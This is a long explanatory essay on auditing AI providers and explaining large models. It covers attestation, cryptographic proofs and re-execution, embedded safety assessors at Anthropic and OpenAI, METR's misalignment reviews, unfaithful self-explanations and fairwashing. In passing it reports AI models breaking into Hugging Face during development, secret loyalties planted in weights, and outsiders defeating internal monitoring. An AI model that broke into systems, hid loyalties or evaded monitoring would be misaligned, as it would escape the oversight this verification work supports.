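Developers could build a model that people can follow from the start, instead of taking a finished one apart. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, and said people are too quick to assume that it reduces accuracy. In one of her examples, a few rules that anyone could read, based on age, sex and criminal record, predicted reoffending about as well as the proprietary algorithm COMPAS.

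Her argument is strongest for data that fit in a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions. A short list of rules cannot write a paragraph about painkillers, and making language models interpretable has so far involved a substantial trade-off. In 2023 Hewitt and colleagues introduced Backpack models, which store several "sense vectors" for each word and calculate each prediction as a weighted sum of them. This lets a researcher see what a given sense of a word contributes to a prediction. Their model needed 170 million weights to match an ordinary one with 124 million, about 37% more, and both were tiny by current standards.

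In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This let them trace completely how the models performed some simple tasks. In one case, a handful of components recorded whether a quotation in a piece of code opened with a single or a double mark, then closed it with the same one. But these models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep larger models equally easy to understand.

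A company that sells answers by the token has little reason to accept such costs unless customers or regulators insist. An interpretable design also wouldn't stop the company from steering the model. Hewitt and colleagues edited the sense vectors for "MacBook" so that their model associated the computer with HP instead of Apple. They could do this because they knew where the model stored the association.

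## Checks that do not rest on the company's word

To check a bill for hidden reasoning, an auditor needs to know how many tokens the model generated, and only the provider has that record. Customers need an audit because the provider keeps its model and computation secret, but the same secrecy forces the auditor to rely on the provider's own evidence. *Token Inflation* calls this the trust paradox. In the most permissive setting tested, a dishonest provider could inflate the hidden token count by an average of 1,469% without detection, so a customer who owed $100 for hidden reasoning would be billed about $1,569.

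The problem also arises outside billing. Anthropic could not clear itself of the sabotage accusations in November 2026, because any logs it released would have come from the company itself. Statistical tests for model substitution don't rely on company records, but they need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. *Token Inflation* concludes that an audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control, which could come from trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs or running the request again elsewhere.

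### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter through software. Attestation is a signed statement from such hardware about which program and model it is running. A typical design has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. When the service starts, the system computes a fingerprint of the program and another of the model's weights. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one.
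3. The customer's app sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprints, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.
4. The app checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with published ones. Only then does it send the question, encrypted so that only the program in the sealed area can read it.

A matching fingerprint proves that a genuine chip was running that program with those weights, but not that the program is harmless. The chip will also sign the fingerprint of a program that adds a steering vector, so somebody trustworthy has to read the code first.

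Trusted hardware causes only a small slowdown. In 2025 Marcin Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss in the output of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. Cai and colleagues also regard trusted hardware as much less computationally demanding than cryptographic proofs, but point out that it requires particular equipment. Apple has used a similar design since 2024 to run AI features too demanding for a phone. The largest language models run on many chips at once, so the protection has to cover all the chips and the connections between them.

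Customers still have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This exception matters because the operator has the chip in the building and is best placed to attack it. In October 2025 academics published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel servers. A dishonest operator can use such a key to sign a false statement. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless host or an employee who tampers with the software, but less well against a determined owner.

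### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on who has access to the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with outside researchers and released in November. The provider publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the answer came from those weights, and the customer's software checks the proof against the commitment. A provider that used a cheaper model, or a steering vector that the committed computation didn't include, would have no practical way to produce a proof that passed.

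Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving an answer | About 72 times the normal GPU time, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
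| Sending the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking it | About 21 seconds on a single processor thread |

A provider that spends 0.1 cents of GPU time on an answer would spend about 7 cents, or 70 times as much, proving it. This is still a large improvement. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use, though the two figures come from different models and equipment. A provider could limit the expense by proving only the answers that customers challenge. If they challenged one in 1,000, GPU costs would rise by about 7%. Customers would need a signed copy of each answer so that the provider couldn't disown it later.

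FlashProve is not ready for everyday use with the largest models. Its test model is big, but a model that used all 400 billion weights for every token would presumably take far more computation to prove. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving a complete run of a language model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues consider full proofs too computationally demanding and look for lighter ones in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

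The user also has to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote one checker in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. An error in the checker could let a false proof through. An error in the program that writes the proofs couldn't do that by itself, but it might leak information about the weights.

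### Running the request again

A simpler check is to give the same request to someone else who has the model. The second run may not match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and one changed token can alter everything after it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal activity. While the provider's model writes, software records compact fingerprints of that activity, designed to tolerate small rounding differences. The checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through her own copy of the model and compares the resulting activity with the fingerprints. This comparison shows whether the provider changed the model, the prompt or the precision of the weights.

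According to *TOPLOC*, this check takes a fraction of the original computation because the checker already has the answer and can process all its tokens together instead of generating them one by one. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,024-token answer, which is less than a two-thousandth of the size of FlashProve's proof.

The checker needs to rerun only a random sample. If a provider cheats on a share c of its requests and she checks n of them, the chance that she catches at least one is

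1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If a provider cheats on 5% of requests, checking 60 requests by rerunning them gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that each rerun is conclusive and that the provider has to hand over its fingerprints before it learns which requests will be checked.

Rerunning requests works well for open models. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights to a second party, such as a regulator or an auditor working on the developer's premises. Customers would then have to trust that party, which would also read their messages and the operator's system prompts.

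| Method | What it can prove | What remains on trust | Main obstacle for the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip ran a given program and model | The chip maker, the building and whoever read the code | Operators have to install it across many chips |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this answer | The checking software and the cryptography | About 72 times the GPU time |
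| Re-execution | The sampled answers came from the claimed model | The second party and the random choice of sample | The second party needs the weights |

### What a matching fingerprint means

Suppose an auditor examines the model that the pharmacy chain rents and publishes a report that includes the fingerprint of the weights, which begins 7c3e. When a customer opens the pharmacy's app, the app requests an attestation from the developer's server, checks the signature and finds the same fingerprint. The customer then has good evidence that her answer will come from the audited model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes this use as technically feasible with current methods. If the developer had modified the model since the audit, the fingerprint would differ and the customer would know that the auditor's results might no longer apply.

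The attestation does not show the customer whether the model is honest or safe. If an employee had trained a secret loyalty into the weights and the auditor had missed it, the attestation would still confirm that the customer was talking to that model. It also does not reveal the pharmacy's instruction about the house brand, because the fingerprint of the weights is the same with or without it. A proof could cover the whole input, but if the pharmacy kept its part secret, the customer would learn only that the model had received some instructions.

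### What auditors can see

Somebody still has to examine the model and the company behind it, and what they can find depends on what the company lets them see:

| Access | What an auditor can do | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black box: questions and answers only | Repeat customers' questions and compare services | Rare triggers and the cause of a suspicious pattern |
| Weights | Search for planted behaviour and record a fingerprint | Prompts, routing and steering in the live service |
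| Staff and records | Read prompts, logs and training data, and ask who decided what | Files nobody mentions and questions she doesn't think to ask |

An auditor with access to the pharmacy chain's records could find and read the house-brand instruction in minutes. With only black-box access, she could at best detect a pattern in the model's answers, and access to the weights wouldn't help her.

Access to staff and records also exposes weaknesses in how a company monitors its models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, has examined companies' internal monitoring in two exercises listed in its *Updates*. Outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring at Anthropic in early 2026 and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI in the autumn, and they found new vulnerabilities both times.

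Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the released version could not have caught the problem. Apollo Research sells evaluations and so benefits from wider access, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

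### What METR could conclude in October 2026

METR had limited access when it audited Anthropic's August risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight".

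Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

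The reviewers could not check Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) against the company's records, so they could assess its argument better than its facts. Their job also did not include finding out whether Anthropic treats customers fairly. The report does address one concern close to secret loyalties, the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, but its table of contents shows that the discussion of it takes up less than a page.

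Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto limits how much readers can infer from published reviews, since they can't know whether a company has blocked others.

Even limited access can help an outside reviewer check a company's claims. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from an older model automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

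### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The following month the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get this access. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

The first results came on 5 November, when METR used its access as an assessor to question Anthropic's judgement in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

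METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could list the important evidence it had to leave out and say that its findings depended on it. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but for much of the argument they still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is more independent.

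OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
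| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses rewards | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, the assessors may say so and explain how that limits their conclusions. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

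Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce's staff can read models' full chains of thought, including those of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this isn't employee-level access, but its staff can ask for more and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. The public won't see the results for the internal model, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

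NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because assessors learn from them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

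OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when early publication would help attackers. But if an assessor found that a company was secretly favouring an advertiser, a delay would mainly give the company time to stop and prepare its defence. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which call for advance notice to the developer, from flaws in a model's behaviour.

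The pilots focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to check customers' bills, the routing of paid requests or the influence of advertisements, so a company could pass all four assessments and still overcharge its customers.

### Who chooses and pays

OpenAI chose its assessors and must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses to survive. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

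Social ties, as well as money, can compromise an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that it isn't captive, but readers can't see any criticism it may have softened or left out.

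Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises, but a bank can't make its examiners leave. METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that an earlier pilot, in which companies had no right to approve the final report, "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

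An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors hired by the factories they inspected reported illegal levels of airborne particles at 7% of plants, when the true figure was 59%. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't establish which mattered most. Measuring air pollution is also easier than judging a language model.

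EU law allows something similar. The EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses them access. Under the Illinois law, developers will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarati factories did.

### What protects an assessor

Embedded assessors rely mostly on their contracts for protection. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board committee, but the agreement, as Transluce describes it, includes no independent arbitrator. California's whistleblower rules for AI developers protect certain employees of those developers, so they don't cover an assessor who works for another organization.

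Employees who talk to assessors also take a risk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR. The three dispute OpenAI's account, and the company told the Associated Press that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell assessors things that could embarrass the company.

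Assessors have begun to set common terms for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets out the minimum conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the evaluation conditions at OpenAI. The standard is voluntary, so a company may refuse access to an assessor who insists on it.

Researchers who have no agreement with a company have even less protection. Auditing a service may require opening several accounts or provoking forbidden answers, which the company's terms of service may prohibit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that under such terms, researchers acting in good faith risk having their accounts suspended or being sued. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and to let independent reviewers decide who qualifies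 for protection against suspension.

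## Why a simple explanation of a large model is never the whole truth

An assessor with access to every prompt, log and weight still has to explain her findings to the public, who will read a page or two at most. Her explanation can be judged by whether it is faithful to what produced the output, plausible to readers, complete (it leaves out nothing that affects the output) and simple (a person can take it in).

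An explanation can be faithful and complete without being simple. A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, fully account for its behaviour, because anyone could use them to reproduce it. But they are far too long for a person to take in. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate that someone reading day and night at normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a small model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, would take seven years to read, and the reader would understand it no better afterwards.

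An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when it is plausible, because nothing warns the reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who believes such an explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The paper adds that even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. In its thought experiment, a tool is said to highlight the words that led to a model's answer, but it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, since sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

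### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers used an attribution graph to trace how the model added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

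The model learned to add because training made correct sums more probable, but it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written. Nothing forced its explanations to match how it adds. Its explanation for 36 plus 59 describes a valid way to add them and is partly right about the role of the 6 and the 9, but the model used a different method.

The researchers' account isn't complete either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The account also describes only one model. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, another model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, a little like moving the hand of a clock.

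### Rudin's dilemma

Many explanation tools build a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the original's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simpler model always agreed with the original, people could use it instead. Where the two disagree, the explanation is wrong about the original, and someone who has only the explanation can't tell whether her case is one of those.

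A high average accuracy can also hide where an explanation's errors fall. Imagine that the pharmacy chain says its assistant recommends ibuprofen, or paracetamol if the customer mentions stomach trouble. This rule correctly predicts the recommendation in 950 of 1,000 test conversations, so the chain calls its explanation 95% accurate. But all 50 errors concern the 100 customers who said they were taking other medicines. The rule is wrong for half of this group, whereas it would be wrong for only five of them if the errors were spread evenly. The chain could publish the rule's accuracy for each group, but someone would first have to think of checking this one.

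Even a stand-in that predicts every output can misrepresent the reasons for those outputs. Rudin's example is the reoffending algorithm COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a stand-in that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in that uses race can predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin suggests calling stand-ins "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

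In November 2026, *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) approvingly quoted the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who concludes from this argument that nobody can trust explanations that are sometimes false. That conclusion is too strong, because the pharmacy's rule is entirely reliable for 900 of the 1,000 customers, who can trust it if someone has found this out and tells them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any simplification loses information, but want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. They apply the same standard to Rudin's alternative, models built to be understood. Researchers had treated attention, a part of language models that weighs earlier words, as a built-in explanation until tests cast doubt on it.

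### What the theorems add

Two recent papers formalize the dilemma using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a shorter program that matched the model on every input would itself be the shortest description of it. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs are affected, or whether users would ever enter them. Rao also shows that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there.

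Suzuki and Wang prove an inequality that applies to language models. Without its minor terms, it is

average surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answers

All three quantities are in bits, and the surprise measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. If the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation can't be short. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain only the parts that matter for a given use.

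The inequality supports this sensible advice less than it seems to. Anyone can specify an answer by writing it out, so an answer's complexity is hardly greater than its length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and most people could read a page of explanation for a page of text. The practical evidence is more persuasive, because models need billions of weights to write well and nobody has found a short description that works as well.

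### Partial and still true

An explanation can be true even if it leaves out almost everything. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to each other, found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that a contrastive explanation is often easier to give than a full causal one. As *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises his point, it requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, so an answer can be complete without covering every cause.

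The pharmacy's customer might want to know why the assistant recommended ibuprofen rather than paracetamol. An auditor repeats the conversation many times with and without the word "swollen", and finds that the assistant nearly always recommends ibuprofen with it and paracetamol without it. "Because you said your back was swollen" is then a true answer. It leaves out billions of multiplications, but the model performs billions of them whichever drug it recommends. Not all philosophers accept that every explanation is contrastive (*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions David-Hillel Ruben's doubts), but the objection to Rudin requires only that some explanations are.

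However, somebody has to choose which contrast to explain. The customer could also have asked why the assistant named the house brand rather than a cheaper packet of the same drug, and the true answer is the line in the system prompt. If the chain explains only why she got ibuprofen rather than paracetamol, its explanation can be entirely true and she still won't learn about that instruction.

### When the explainer has an interest

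*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers who debug their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has rejected a loan application would rather give one that the applicant can't use against it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason that would settle which explanation to give. In a well-known German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different explanations for each individual, all of the form "you would have got the loan if this had been different". *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged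 to that group, or if she had twice her income. Both statements may be true, so the bank can give the second and lower its risk of being sued.

Using explanations to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated it with a program that searches for lists of rules that keep this total small:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

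A higher β makes the rules look fairer, and a higher λ makes the list shorter. The researchers tried the program on a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best list of rules agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points, so an auditor who saw only the rules would think the model less than half as unfair as it was. The program could also explain predictions for individual women. For each of the 2,634 women tested, all of whom the model had predicted to earn $50,000 or less, it found rules that gave the same result and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

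Fairwashing is hard to detect. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that fairwashed rules also work for people who weren't in the original data, and even for other models. Auditors can check whether a stand-in is much less accurate for one group than another, as it was for the pharmacy's 100 customers. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that every imperfect stand-in shows some difference, and that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) is more encouraging. It repeated a known attack that hides a discriminatory factor from two popular explanation tools. Its test always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones, though real auditors may face attacks that nobody has published.

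Bordt and colleagues recommend testing a model's decisions instead of relying on its explanations. To check a bank's explanations, an examiner has to be able to submit applications to the model. With that access, she can test the decisions directly, for instance by submitting the same applications with only the applicant's sex changed.

### From loan decisions to language models

Bordt and colleagues limited their technical argument to models that make decisions from tables of data. Such a model and its stand-in both produce a yes, a no or a score, so it is easy to check whether they agree. Judging whether two paragraphs about painkillers agree is much harder, so a figure like 95% has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. But the problem of choice gets worse, because a loan model could have given one other answer, while a chatbot could have given countless others, each a possible contrast.

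A language model can also explain itself, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the model has no access to information about how it reached its answer, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer. Post-training could add to the problem, because people who rate explanations can't see the computation behind them and can reward only what sounds right.

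These explanations can still help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and the best ones corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can help with prediction and still misdescribe the mechanism. For example, someone who wrongly believed that Claude adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would still predict its answer correctly.

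It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, then checked whether the decision changed. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found improvement with size in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. These two studies used different tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about faithfulness.

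Companies also use language models to turn technical explanations of other systems' decisions into plain prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) compared the results when they gave the model a person's protected characteristic, such as sex, when they withheld it, and when they swapped it for another. They found significant disparities between social groups in every dataset and with every model, so simplifying an explanation can itself introduce bias.

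Looking inside the model doesn't always settle which explanation is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits in a small network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that how well an explanation fits a model is nevertheless well defined. The two positions are compatible because several explanations may fit a model while many others, including the schoolbook account of Claude's addition, can still be wrong.

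The advice to test decisions directly carries over best to language models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests models that decide on job, loan and university applications. It looks for factors that significantly change the decisions but don't appear in the models' written reasoning, and it finds some in hiring.

### What a company can say simply and truly

Some short statements about a large model can be true without qualification, because they concern its inputs, its outputs or the people in charge of it, and not its computation. With invented figures, the pharmacy chain could tell its customers:

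| Statement | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "In a test of 1,000 questions, 40 answers were wrong" | Repeat the test | Whether this answer is wrong |
| "The assistant retrieved these three pages" | Read the log | Whether the answer follows from them |
| "We write its instructions, and the developer can change the model" | Read the contract and access records | Whether either has changed something today |
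| "Our instruction raises mentions of our own brand from 30% to 40%" | Run the assistant with and without it | How the instruction has this effect inside the model |

The error rate should come with a date and a model version, because an update can make it obsolete. With 40 errors in 1,000 questions, the true rate for similar questions is probably between 3% and 5%, but it could be much higher for customers who take other medicines. A list of sources can also mislead readers. In the Munich case, Google's overview linked to pages that did not support its claims about the publisher.

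The chain would willingly publish its error rate but leave out the effect of its instruction. A regulator or an independent auditor therefore has to decide which of these statements the chain must make, and which groups of customers need their own error rates.

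## What explanations do for the people who read them

Suppose a regulator requires the pharmacy chain to tell customers that its assistant is instructed to favour the house brand. The statement is short and true, but it protects customers only if they understand it and act on it. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people, with mixed results at best. Readers often become more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

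### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out step by step how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for plain facts, such as the capitals of countries. People notice at once when they don't know a capital, but they can mistake their familiarity with zips for knowledge of how zips work.

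Explanations of AI can also make people overestimate how well they understand it. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training how much each input had contributed to a model's predictions. They ran supervised sessions with 40 participants and an online study with 107. Participants rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. A company that only asks its customers whether an explanation was clear will therefore get results that overstate how well they understood it.

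The reasoning that models write gets poor ratings, even though ratings are an easy standard. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small open models to answer questions about events that overlapped in time. They trained them on four kinds of worked reasoning: the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and correct derivations generated by a simple program. Three of the four models learned most from the raw reasoning.

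The researchers then had 100 people rate five examples each, with 25 people per kind of text. The raw reasoning averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and consistency with the facts, while the program's derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Readers also found the raw reasoning the most tiring and frustrating. Its length alone may explain that, and the experiment was about training small models, so it doesn't show that a capable model has to reason unreadably. But an operator that shows customers the full reasoning may satisfy a demand for openness even if most of them learn nothing from it.

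### Catching the model's mistakes

Understanding a model ought to help people notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone in the main groups saw the same flats and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat.

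People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no better than others at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at correcting it when it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model made this mistake because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, a figure these participants could see on the screen.

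The researchers suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the flat. When they added a note saying that a flat was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. The experiments are old, and a pricing formula is far simpler than a language model, but a similar warning would be easy to add. The pharmacy's assistant could warn a customer that it is often wrong about people who take other medicines, which may help her more than an account of how it works.

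### Longer explanations and dishonest ones

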